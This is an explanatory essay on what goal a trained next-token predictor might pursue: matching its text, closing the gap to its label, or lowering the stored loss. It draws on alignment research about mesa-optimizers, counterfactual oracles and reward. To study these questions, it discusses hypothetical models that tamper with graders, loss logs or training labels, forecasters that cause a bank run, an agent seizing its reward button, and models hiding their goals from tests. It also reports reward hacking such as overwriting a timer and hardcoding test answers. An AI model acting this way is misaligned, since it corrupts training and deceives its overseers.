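# Whether a learned predictor would care about its loss or about the data it predicts

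## How a predictor is trained and what it would mean for it to have a goal

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of one. Developers train the model mainly by running it over an enormous body of existing text, scoring each prediction against the token that actually came next, and adjusting the network to improve the scores. The score is called the loss, and lower is better. Chatbots and AI agents start out as predictors of this kind, and further training turns them into assistants.

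Researchers in AI safety ask what goal a network trained this way would have, if it developed one. Reducing the loss is an obvious candidate, since every adjustment in training served to do that. Another is predicting the text accurately. The two are easy to confuse because in ordinary training a model can lower its loss only by predicting better. They differ once a model can also lower its loss by changing the computer that scores it or the text it is scored against. In this discussion, a model "cares" about the loss if it selects its outputs for their effect on the loss, whether or not it has feelings.

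### One training step

Take the words "So long and thanks for", an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. The network computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and a fixed function (softmax) converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With a toy vocabulary of four words, the textbook's model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The recorded text continues with "all". That recorded token is the label. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the label and takes the negative logarithm:

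L = −ln p(recorded token)

The cross-entropy loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The general formula compares two whole probability distributions, but the recorded text puts all the probability on a single token, so every other term is zero. The loss therefore doesn't depend on how the model spread the remaining probability over the other tokens. A probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), 0.25 gives 1.39, and 0.05 gives 3.00. The loss is zero only when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1.

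For a longer text, the program averages the losses from each prediction. Suppose a passage has five tokens, which makes four predictions, and the model gives the four labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.05. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.11 and 3.00, and the average is 1.30 nats. More than half of the total loss comes from the last token, which the model gave the lowest probability.

Next the program works backwards through the network to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A large model has billions of them. For each weight, the program computes whether a small increase would have raised or lowered the average loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it loads the next batch of text and repeats the procedure.

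Jurafsky and Martin call this stage pretraining, and two more stages usually follow. Instruction tuning keeps the same cross-entropy loss but changes the data to instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment then typically uses reinforcement learning, in which training makes high-reward responses more likely.

### What the network receives

What enters the network and what stays outside it matters for the question of goals. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on building language models, the data loader takes five consecutive tokens, t0 to t4. The first four become the input and the last four become the labels, so the two lists are the same text shifted by one place. The program passes the labels to the loss function and does not append them to the input. A mask stops each position from drawing on later ones, so the network can make all four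 predictions in parallel without access to the answers.

The model therefore predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, even where its own predictions differed. This is called teacher forcing, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) describes it as the implicit standard for today's language models. Some methods change the earlier tokens but keep the labels the same. Scheduled sampling, an older technique, replaces some of the recorded tokens with tokens the model generated, while Fahes and colleagues' method blends the recorded tokens with the model's predictions.

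Under teacher forcing, a prediction has no effect on the rest of the document. If the model had put 0.99 on "the" after "So long and thanks for", its loss on that token would have been high, but its next input would still have been "all". When a model generates text in ordinary use, the program picks a token using the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, and the next prediction is based on the extended text. No loss is computed, because there is no recorded token to compare the prediction with.

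The network does not receive the loss value either. The training program computes it after the network produces its output, uses it to change the weights, and usually logs it so that engineers can monitor the run. The loss affects the network only through these weight changes. When the next batch arrives, the network is slightly different, but it has no record of how it scored.

A model could still have a concept of its loss. Each label becomes an input one position later, so a network has, in principle, the information to compare the label with its earlier prediction and roughly estimate its own loss. Models also learn from text that explains training. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes that explains loss functions from scratch, remarks that models can learn from the notes themselves. A capable predictor could well end up with an accurate idea of what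 its loss is, but this leaves open whether it chooses its outputs in order to lower that loss.

### Selected for one thing, aiming at another

The usual vocabulary for this gap comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's mechanism, not its effects. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the search was done by its designer, not by the cap.

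The training procedure is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches for settings of the weights that reduce the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this the base objective, and for a predictor it is the average loss. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being Greek for "below", as a counterpart to "meta"), and the criterion by which it ranks its possible outputs is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever internal criterion happened to produce good scores on the training data and, unlike the base objective, is not written by programmers.

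People's taste for sugar shows that a selected system can have goals other than the one that selected it. Evolution selected humans for leaving offspring. Hanada notes that a taste for sweet food helped because it led our ancestors to scarce nutrition, and that the same taste makes people overweight now that sugar is cheap. Someone who takes a second slice of cake wants the cake, and evolution's criterion plays no part in the decision. Even people who understand that criterion use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example, but they call it only an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. They point out that evolution shapes brains only indirectly, through DNA, whereas training sets every weight in a network directly. The analogy also doesn't show how often selected systems develop other goals, or which goals to expect.

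Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same point against people who dismiss language models as mere next-token predictors. Evolution built human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum thinks about the sum. In one of the essay's examples, Anthropic researchers studied how a Claude model works out where a line of text will break. They found that the network tracks the position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating them. Prediction training created this mechanism, but nothing in it resembles an aim to predict. The argument is a reason not to infer quickly that a predictor seeks low loss, and an equally strong reason not to assume that it must at least be trying to match its text.

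You can't tell from a model's behaviour in training whether it has a goal, or which one. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gives the example of a model that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. A model that heads for the exit and one that heads for the arrow would behave identically on these mazes. They would behave differently only in a new maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle. Similarly, a low loss on recorded text is compatible with many mesa-objectives, and with a network that has none.

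### Whether predictors contain optimizers at all

That last possibility is a live one. Hubinger and colleagues say outright that there need not be a mesa-objective, because training may produce a bundle of well-tuned rules of thumb that searches for nothing. They offer a toy model of when search should pay. Let P be the total optimization that training can supply, N the number of different situations that each need their own solution, x the amount of search that the model does for itself when it runs, and f(x) what it costs training to build a model that can search that much. Each situation then benefits from

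(P − f(x))/N + x

When N is large, the training procedure spreads its effort thinly and the first term shrinks, so a model that searches for itself does better. Web text is about as varied as training data gets, which on this account favours search. People, who pursue goals, wrote most of it, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to model human planning could reuse the same machinery to plan. They also say that the toy model rests on questionable simplifications, and one is plainly doubtful for text, where millions of documents share a single grammar.

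The limited computation a network can do for each answer also puts a ceiling on x. In pretraining this ceiling is low. Every input token is recorded text, so the model can't write down intermediate steps, and its whole search has to fit within the network's fixed number of layers. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested how many steps of a simple graph search language models can carry out in a single pass through the network. GPT-5.4 managed at most seven steps when given a few worked examples. Larger models could handle more branches, but hardly any longer paths.

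These models do show a limited form of planning that falls short of search. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models from the open Qwen-3 family prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because the word after it is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, while the smallest ones always answered "a". The researchers found features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) for "accountant" that were active before the article. When they switched these features off, the model did worse on the "an" cases, and when they amplified them fivefold in cases where a model had failed, it did much better. When writing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

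The interventions strengthen the result because they test whether the network uses the information, not just whether the information is present. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction, and Hanna and Ameisen point out that one could read future tokens off a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Even so, representing one upcoming word and fitting the article to it falls far short of comparing candidates against an explicit criterion. The experiment shows a little foresight, but it doesn't show whether the model has a mesa-objective.

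People disagree about the larger question, including those who build the models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats a pretrained model as something like an author who can simulate many characters. If the model continues a story in which David schemes for a promotion, the scheming belongs to David and would be a mistake to count as the network's own mesa-objective. The paper then describes two opposing views of the network behind the characters. In one, the network is itself an agent and plays the characters for its own reasons. In the other, it works like an operating system on which the characters run, and has no goals beyond producing probable text. Marks and colleagues do not claim to know how far either view is right.

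Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that developers can train a predictor that is very unlikely to become an agent. Their design learns from a fixed dataset, and its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Steering the world towards serious harm would take coordinated errors across many separate questions. Predictors with that pattern of errors should be rare among all those that training could produce, and nothing in the training signal favours them. They prove from these premises that the probability of a dangerous predictor is small, but they argue for the rarity without demonstrating it. The proof is for a special design that keeps "someone claimed this" apart from "this is true" throughout its data. They are more worried about ordinary language models, because they think that training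 to imitate human writing plausibly leads to imitating human drives.

No existing test can determine whether a given network has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues explained in 2019 that researchers understood little of what goes on inside neural networks and had no general, precise definition of an optimizer to check them against. Interpretability has improved since, as the Qwen-3 experiments show, but nobody has yet found a complete objective inside a language model or shown that there isn't one. We can therefore only ask what a predictor would pursue if it had a goal.

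Suppose a model in training can also use its outputs to run commands on the machine that trains it. The next sentence in the text contains a hard token, to which the model would ordinarily give a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.00 nats. By putting all its computation into predicting the sentence, the model could raise that probability to 0.5 and reduce the loss to 0.69 nats. Or it could use the same computation to get a zero written into the loss log, a value it could reach by prediction alone only if it gave the token a probability of 1. Its prediction would then be no better than before. Which of the two would the model do?

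## What "caring about the loss" could mean

That depends on what the model is trying to make small. A model that aims to match the text would work on the hard sentence, because writing a zero in the log wouldn't improve the match, while a model that aims for a low number in the log would write the zero. A third option, which the example leaves out, is to replace the hard token in the data file with an easy one. The prediction would then match the label, but the model would understand the text no better. "Minimizing the loss" accurately describes all three options, which were first distinguished in an exchange of comments in September 2019.

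### Dai and Turner on a safe oracle

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Its answers can still affect what happens. If people trust its forecast that share prices will rise, they buy, and prices rise. Stuart Armstrong's design for a "counterfactual oracle" tries to remove any advantage in making self-fulfilling forecasts. The oracle learns only from a random selection of questions, and nobody sees its answers to those until the outcome is known. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) restated the design as a form of supervised learning. People or programs produce the label without seeing the oracle's output, and a simple automated grader then measures the distance between label and output. Since only the grader sees the output, Dai reasoned, the oracle can neither hack its score nor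 make its own forecast come true.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that the oracle is "not Platonically graded on how correct it is", because the grader is a physical machine in the same world and the oracle's output could affect it. Turner didn't think a more secure grader would solve the problem, because the developers would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. Dai asked whether an output in a memory buffer could hack anything, and whether the risk was at least much smaller than with labels that people write after reading the oracle's answer.

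Paul Christiano then turned the discussion to what kind of model training would produce, and Dai described two candidates. The first minimizes the actual loss, which is the real distance between output and label. The second minimizes the computed loss, which is whatever number the grading machine outputs. Given a chance, only the second kind will hack the grader. The two behave identically in any training episode without a hack, so developers might have to look inside a model to tell which kind it is. Dai thought that if developers could ensure they got the first kind, they would have dealt with Turner's worry.

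In a follow-up comment, Dai saw that they wouldn't. A model that wants output and label to be close can leave the grader alone and change the label. It would have to break out of its confinement first, which may be impossible, but it would still look for a way. Dai concluded that developers really want a model that tries to come close to the label but chooses its output as though nothing it did could affect that label, whether or not this is true. He called this a rather unnatural kind of agent, and added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind.

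An agent that tries to match its data without considering changing the data is perhaps less strange than it sounds. Someone copying out a manuscript doesn't consider altering the original, although that would also make the two agree, because the goal is to reproduce what is already written. Such a goal is coherent and common among people, but whether training would give one to a network is a separate question.

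### The three objectives written out

Let p be the probabilities the model gives to the possible next tokens, let a be anything else it does, such as running a command, and let y be the label. E stands for expected value.

A model with a text-matching objective tries to predict the recorded text and takes that text as fixed. It has a forecast q of what the label will be, and it chooses p to minimize

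E[−ln p(y)], with y drawn from q

Neither p nor a affects q in this calculation. The model may have learned that it could alter the label, but it doesn't use that information when it chooses.

A model with a gap-minimizing objective tries to make prediction and label agree, by changing either one. It chooses p and a together to minimize

E[−ln p(y)], with y drawn from q(p, a)

The loss is the same, but the label now depends on what the model does.

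A model with a stored-loss objective tries to make the loss value recorded on the computer small, however that comes about. It chooses p and a to minimize

E[V(p, a)]

where V is the value that ends up in the record. This is Dai's computed loss. His "actual loss" turned out to cover both of the other objectives, depending on whether the model counts its own influence on the label. When the difference between gap-minimizing and stored-loss doesn't matter, "loss-directed" covers both.

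In ordinary pretraining, the model can't run commands, its output can't reach the file that holds the labels, and the training program computes V as −ln p(y). So q(p, a) is just q, and the three formulas become the same. The best choice under every objective is then p = q, because a forecaster who can't affect the outcome minimizes its expected log loss by reporting exactly what it believes. Low loss in training therefore can't show which objective a model has.

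A predictor's training program has a log of the loss and a separate calculation that determines the weight changes. The stored-loss objective, as defined here, is about the recorded value. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay about reinforcement learning, similarly distinguishes the reward in the log files from the reward that the training program uses to change the model. Someone could edit the log without affecting training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a model that seeks the reward used in training and would overwrite that value even if the logged reward stayed low. Redwood Research also counts models as reward-seekers if they pursue something just upstream of the reward variable, such as the score a grader would assign. For a predictor, the gap between prediction and label is similarly just upstream of the stored loss.

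A network that estimates its own loss might also care only about that estimate, rather than about the loss log or the label file. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts goals by whether they are about the outside world, the agent's observations, its internal states or its actions. The log and the label file are both in the outside world, while the estimate is an internal state. The essay's "happiness bot", which cares only about being happy, has a goal of this internal kind. A network that cared only about its estimate could succeed by overestimating its own accuracy. None of the three objectives covers this case, and the 2019 exchange doesn't raise it.

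### When a forecast changes the outcome

A model doesn't need to break into a computer for text-matching and gap-minimizing to come apart. It is enough that someone reads its prediction and acts on it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this case mathematically. In their example a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

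f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is accurate at exactly three values, called fixed points. If the AI announces 10%, the probability of a run is 10%, and the same holds for 60% and 90%.

With the log loss, the expected loss is 0.33 nats at 10% or 90% and 0.67 nats at 60%. A gap-minimizing forecaster would instead announce a 97% chance of a run, which makes the actual chance about 94% and gives the lowest expected loss, about 0.25 nats. This forecast would very probably cause a bank run, and it would still be wrong by three percentage points. Its expected loss is lower despite the error because a more extreme forecast makes the outcome more certain, and more certain outcomes can be predicted with less loss.

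A text-matching forecaster takes the chance of a bank run as given and reports it. Each of the three fixed points is consistent with that, and the objective doesn't rank them. The way the forecaster forms its beliefs determines which one it settles on, so its forecast could still contribute to a run, but it wouldn't choose the forecast to cause one.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts when the forecaster has no influence on the outcome, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate, even though an accurate one exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, this is almost always the case. For yes-or-no questions, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, provided that the forecaster's influence is bounded. This is impossible with more than two possible outcomes, and a next-token prediction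 has tens of thousands. Developers therefore can't count on a better-designed loss function to make a gap-minimizing model behave like a text-matching one.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein, 2023) calls an oracle "consequence-blind" if it chooses its prediction without taking the prediction's effects into account, which is the property Dai wanted. The paper describes two kinds of consequence-blind oracle. The first understands its place in the world but has a goal that concerns a world without its influence. The second doesn't know that anyone will see its predictions. The text-matching objective gives an oracle of the first kind, so the oracle doesn't have to be ignorant of its influence. Hudson and colleagues think the first kind is easier to build but would prefer the second, because an AI that doesn't know it can affect the world is easier to keep from doing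 harm.

Predictors that ignore their own influence can still end up searching for self-fulfilling forecasts together. Suppose that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but correctly counts the effect of the other's as part of the world. If each keeps adjusting to the other, they can settle only at a fixed point, so together they are searching for a self-fulfilling forecast, even though neither aims to influence prices.

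### Four cases

The table applies the three objectives to four situations. In each, "the record" means the text in the training file, since the program scores the prediction against that text.

| Situation | Text-matching | Gap-minimizing | Stored-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page was copied with an error: the record says "Sydney" is Australia's capital, and the truth is "Canberra" | Predicts what it expects the record to say | The same, unless it can change the record to fit its prediction | The same, unless it can lower the stored number some other way |
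| A fault logs zero loss whatever the model predicts | Predicts as usual | Predicts as usual | Has no reason to prefer one prediction to another |
| The model has a chance to replace a hard label with an easy one | Leaves the label alone and predicts the hard token | Replaces the label and predicts the easy token | Replaces the label, or writes a low number directly |
| Someone else replaces the hard label with an easy one before scoring, and the model knows | Predicts the new label | Predicts the new label | Predicts the new label |

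The logging fault separates the stored-loss objective from the other two. The fault doesn't change the distance between prediction and label, so a gap-minimizing model still has reason to predict well. A stored-loss model gains nothing by predicting well, because the stored loss is already as low as it can be, though it has no particular reason to predict badly either. If it could cause the fault itself, it would have a reason to do so, and an engineer who looked only at the log would see a perfect score.

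A replaceable label distinguishes a text-matching model from both loss-directed models. Say the model's loss on the hard token would be 3.00 nats, as before, and it could swap in a token with a loss of only 0.11 nats. Both loss-directed models have reason to make the swap. A text-matching model doesn't, because it treats the label as fixed and can do better only by raising the probability of the hard token.

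When someone else makes the same swap, all three models predict the easy token. The text in a text-matching objective is fixed only in that the model leaves its own influence out of the calculation. If an engineer corrects a typo in the training file, a text-matching model that has information about the correction will predict the corrected spelling. The model treats the same change differently depending on who makes it, which makes the objective look unnatural from the outside.

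It also limits how much safety the text-matching objective provides. A text-matching model won't falsify the record itself, but it will still match a record that someone else has falsified. Dai points out that even with a counterfactual oracle, a hostile agent, such as a misaligned AI or an unfriendly government, could take control of the training data. An oracle that foresees this may give answers that serve the hostile agent, because those answers will score well against the new labels.

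### Predicting the record and predicting the truth

None of the three objectives requires the model to say what is true on the Sydney page. A model can care about the data instead of the loss without caring about getting the facts right, because the goal of text-matching is to match what the text says, including its mistakes.

Suppose that one copy in fifty of a certain sentence has "Sydney" where it should have "Canberra", and that nothing else on the page shows which copies are wrong. A model that matches the text gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.02 and "Canberra" 0.98, so its expected loss is 0.10 nats. A model that reports its confidence in the truth might give "Canberra" 0.999 and "Sydney" 0.001. Its expected loss is 0.14 nats, because its loss is 6.9 nats on each copy with the error. Training therefore slightly favours matching the text over reporting the truth. The advantage grows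 when the text contains a hint, such as an earlier line about a trip to the Opera House "in the capital". A good predictor of the text would then give "Sydney" a much higher probability, although it has learned nothing new about Australia.

Bengio and colleagues build their design around this difference. They turn most of the training text into statements about who said what. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "this person said 'Hello!'" is either true or false, and so is "this page says that the capital is Sydney". When the text asserts a claim, such as "the capital is Sydney", the design also includes the claim itself as a hidden variable that may help explain why someone wrote it. The model learns to assign a probability to this variable, so users can ask about the claim directly. An ordinary language model assigns probabilities only to the next token and has no separate variable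 for the claim.

The design depends on the model learning to use the distinction in fields where it seldom sees a directly verified fact, which Bengio and colleagues treat as an assumption for experiments to check. Even if the assumption holds, a model that reports what is true has a different goal from all three in the table, and the difference between caring about the text and caring about the loss would still apply to every model that learns from text in the usual way.

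### Which part of the world the model tracks

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes predictors in terms of "cameras". The metaphor comes from an earlier report by Christiano and colleagues, in which an AI predicts what a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the lens, the correct prediction is a picture of a diamond. A language model's camera is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data. People write web pages, a program collects them, filters discard some, and a tokenizer cuts up the rest. On the Sydney page, the camera shows "Sydney".

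Hubinger and colleagues then ask, for any model, which camera it tracks and how it turns its prediction of what that camera will show into an output. They use "camera" to mean any way of measuring something in the world. A model whose goal was more paperclips would track a camera that counts them.

One model that Hubinger and colleagues consider is "an agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss". Its camera shows which data points are in the training set, assuming the model is in training, and it outputs the probabilities that minimize the loss relative to what it expects to find there. This agent is close to having a text-matching objective. It tracks the text and uses the loss only as a rule for turning its expectations into probabilities, which under this loss means reporting them as they are. Nothing in the description refers to a log or a grading machine. The agent would be gap-minimizing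 if its picture of the training set included the effects of its own actions, but the description leaves this open. Hubinger and colleagues class the agent as a kind of reward maximizer, so a reader who goes by that label could easily mistake it for a stored-loss model.

Another is an agent that tracks the prompts it will receive over a long period and their correct continuations, and chooses a whole policy to maximize its total accuracy. It might predict badly now if that makes later text easier to predict. This is a gap-minimizing objective spread over many predictions (how far ahead such a model looks is a separate question). A false zero in the loss log would not help it, because that doesn't make any prediction more accurate.

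Hubinger and colleagues hope for a predictor with fixed, physical cameras. It might track "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", and it outputs whatever those cameras are most likely to show next. This is a text-matching objective for text at a definite place and time. Its prediction for the Sydney page can differ from the loss-minimizing agent's. If the error crept in between the website and the training file, a model that tracks the website predicts "Canberra", while one that tracks the training set predicts "Sydney". Likewise, editing the training file in 2026 doesn't change what the websites showed in 2022. "Matching the text" therefore isn't fully defined until one specifies which text, and the table assumes a model that tracks the training file.

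A model may also leave open where its data comes from. A general inductor, as Hubinger and colleagues call it, considers many hypotheses about the source and weights them by how well they have predicted the data so far. It is trying to match the text, but it might conclude that the text comes from a simulation whose operators can change it at will. Dai also lists this as a remaining problem, because an oracle that came to believe in such operators might produce the output they wanted.

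This list has no separate entry for the stored-loss objective. In camera terms, a model with that objective would have its camera pointed at the loss log and would choose whichever output made the reading best. Hubinger and colleagues describe the paperclip maximizer the same way, with paperclips in place of the log. By their two questions, a stored-loss model is therefore more like a paperclip maximizer than like their loss-minimizing agent. The paperclip maximizer acts on the world to change what its camera shows, whereas a predictor with fixed cameras only predicts what they will show.

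A predictor that doesn't tamper with its cameras could still interfere with other things. The forum version of the same work, by evhub (Hubinger's username), Jermyn and colleagues (2023), discusses a model that manages its own computing resources and comes to treat the rest of the world as one of them. It might then reorganize the world to help it predict, without changing any labels. The formula for text-matching doesn't rule this out, because it holds the label fixed but doesn't restrict where the model gets the computation that improves its forecast.

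Hubinger and colleagues also propose tests that could help tell these models apart. One is to tell a model that a certain garbage string will modify its computer to give it more of whatever it might care about, and see whether it outputs the string. A stored-loss model would have a reason to do so if the promised result were a low recorded loss. Another is to tell the model that people will carry out whatever experiment it predicts they will run next, then ask it for the experiment and the result. A gap-minimizing model would favour simple experiments with predictable results, and this preference should disappear when the model is told that people will ignore its answer. These tests look only at behaviour, so a model concealing what it cares about could pass them. A failure would also be hard to interpret. A text-matching model that took the prompt for the opening of a story about a scheming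 AI might output the garbage string because that is how such stories go.

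## The argument that reward is not the optimization target, applied to prediction

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that what reward does during training should not be confused with what the trained agent wants. Reward is the score in reinforcement learning, and one standard textbook defines the field as learning to act so as to maximize it. People have concluded that a trained agent would therefore want high reward. The same reasoning applied to prediction would be that a predictor with a goal would aim for low loss, because every weight change in pretraining serves to reduce the loss. Turner writes that he still believed reward was the agent's goal when he finished a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning. In 2019 he had warned Dai about an oracle that would look for ways to hurt its developers, and the 2022 essay rejects the assumption behind that warning.

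### Turner's argument

The argument starts from what reward does mechanically. After an agent acts, the training program computes a reward and uses that number to change the agent's weights. The agent doesn't have to perceive the number. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater".

Turner's example of an update is a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as noticing that the shop is nearby, expecting a fun evening with friends, and deciding to take out a wallet. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. He corrected this in November 2022, because an update makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and may do so by building new computations. He still thinks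 that updates tend to build on what is already there. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from all large furry animals.

The computations that lead to a reward need not be about reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing the trash and the can, so the reward strengthens those computations. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, no update has strengthened a plan to get the button pressed, so the robot has no evident reason to press it.

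An early version of the robot might have thought "putting trash away leads to reward", and training might have strengthened that thought instead. Turner replies that a robot working in a room with blue walls could equally have thought "putting trash away leads to the wall being blue", and nobody expects it to end up caring about blue walls. In both cases, we would need a specific explanation of how the thought arose.

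It follows that a trained agent need not value reward. Turner also makes the stronger claim that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not primarily value reward, which requires further premises. One is that the robot will come to care about trash before it has any developed idea of reward. Another is that a robot that cares about tidy rooms has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up trash. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, notes that such a robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values. That would also be dangerous, but the robot would be protecting its goal of tidy rooms rather than pursuing reward.

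The steps up to "need not" come close to just describing the algorithm and are hard to dispute. The step to "will not" is a forecast about which computations form first, and it could be right for only some kinds of agent.

Turner considers the reply that training selects for agents that get high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek reward. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he uses evolution as a counterexample. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

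There are also theorems that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner thinks they don't apply to real agents. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding. An algorithm that meets the theorems' conditions will eventually send its agent across the world to take the drug, because the conditions require it to try every action. People don't work like this, and an AI that did would soon destroy itself.

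To make the claim testable, Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choices, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without reward. For example, it would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. The agent doesn't need to represent reward explicitly or run an internal search, so the definition is broader than that of a mesa-optimizer, which is defined by its internal mechanism.

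For a predictor, the corresponding choice is between a low loss and a good prediction when it can have only one. A model that minimizes the stored loss value would choose the low loss. A model that minimizes the gap between its prediction and the label would swap a hard label for an easy one. Whether that makes it look like a loss optimizer depends on whether the task is to predict the original text or the text as it stands after the swap.

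In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. Model-free methods learn from the rewards that actions brought, without predicting consequences in advance. Policy gradient methods adjust the agent's action probabilities directly. REINFORCE (1992) is the classic example, and PPO (2017) is a refinement widely used to train language models.

### Agents that plan, and developers who select

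The limit is there because an agent can clearly choose plans by predicted reward, even if the argument about the robot and the trash is correct. It can use a model of its environment to predict how much reward each plan would bring, then pick the plan with the highest prediction.

The writer Gwern argues that the exception is broad enough to undermine the rule, because a model-free algorithm can produce an agent of this planning kind. His example is a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward at first. A simple network with no inputs, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If someone then stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one. It learned an action, and reward isn't its target in any sense. Gwern contrasts this with a recurrent network (one with a memory) that is trained by the same algorithm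 and receives the history of its own rewards as input. When the reward moves, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, although its weights no longer change. Training has produced an agent that finds out which lever gives the reward and pulls it.

Gwern is right that one can't infer what a trained network does from the fact that its training algorithm does no planning. But the lever example doesn't show a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling the right lever is both the task and the way to get reward. Testing for one would require offering the network a false entry in its reward history and seeing whether it preferred that to a real reward from a lever.

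The recurrent network in this example can track reward because reward is one of its inputs. A language model also adapts within a document without any change to its weights, but its inputs are the recorded tokens. It receives each label as an input one position later and never receives the loss. If pretraining builds an inner learner of the kind Gwern describes, the information it receives is about the text.

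Turner and Gwern disagreed more sharply about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. Turner denied that the system cares about its reward, arguing that most of its strength comes from the learned evaluations and not from searching on the reward directly. Gwern replied that the network is only a shortcut, because with enough search the program would reach the ends of games, where the true reward corrects any mistakes in the evaluations. Go programs of this type give away territory when they are ahead, because the reward depends only on winning, not on the margin.

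Gwern has the stronger argument about whether AlphaZero tries to win. But AlphaZero's search covers only legal moves, and no sequence of legal moves can edit the score on the training computer. It plans for reward as its model of the game defines it, so it would tamper with the score only if that model also covered the computer that records it. Planning for reward therefore differs from wanting the stored number to be high, much as reducing the gap between a prediction and its label differs from wanting a low number in the log.

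Another objection is that the people who build agents pursue reward, even if the agents do not. A forum post on "capabilities researchers", those who try to make AI systems more powerful, points out that they invent algorithms, compare the scores of the resulting agents and keep what scores best across many tasks. Its author expects the algorithms to become better at producing reward maximizers as a result. He guesses that an agent trained to find cheese in a maze with Dreamer, a powerful general algorithm, would look more like a reward maximizer than agents that other researchers had trained only so that they could study them. Turner agreed that the point was worth making, but he thought this human selection was probably too weak to produce agents that care about reward.

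Developers of language models select on loss in the same way. They compare architectures, settings and training runs, usually by logged loss. A false log could therefore affect which model they keep, even if it had no effect on the weight updates. But this selection pressure is small, because picking the best of a hundred runs supplies less than seven bits of selection, while the weight updates in a single run draw on trillions of tokens.

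### What Turner changed his mind about

By 2025 language models were often caught cheating on their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this had refuted his argument. He answered in a later essay that "reward hacking" covers two things. In reward optimization, an agent tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible integer. In specification gaming, an agent finds an unintended way to satisfy the task's measure, for instance by writing the expected answers to software tests directly into a program. Turner wrote that nearly everything observed up to then was specification gaming, and that he had made no claim about that in his 2022 essay.

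Some cases are hard to classify. In an example that readers raised, a model that had to make a function run fast overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. One reader thought this looked like reward optimization. Another replied that the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function, so the model had falsified an input without changing the function. This was tampering in the sense used here, because the model altered the measuring process, but it doesn't show whether the model wanted a high reward, a low timer reading or just to finish the task. A predictor that swaps a label raises the same difficulty, since the label is an input to the loss calculation.

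A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Turner lists several things a model might mean by "to get higher reward, I should do X." It may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in the text it learned from. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

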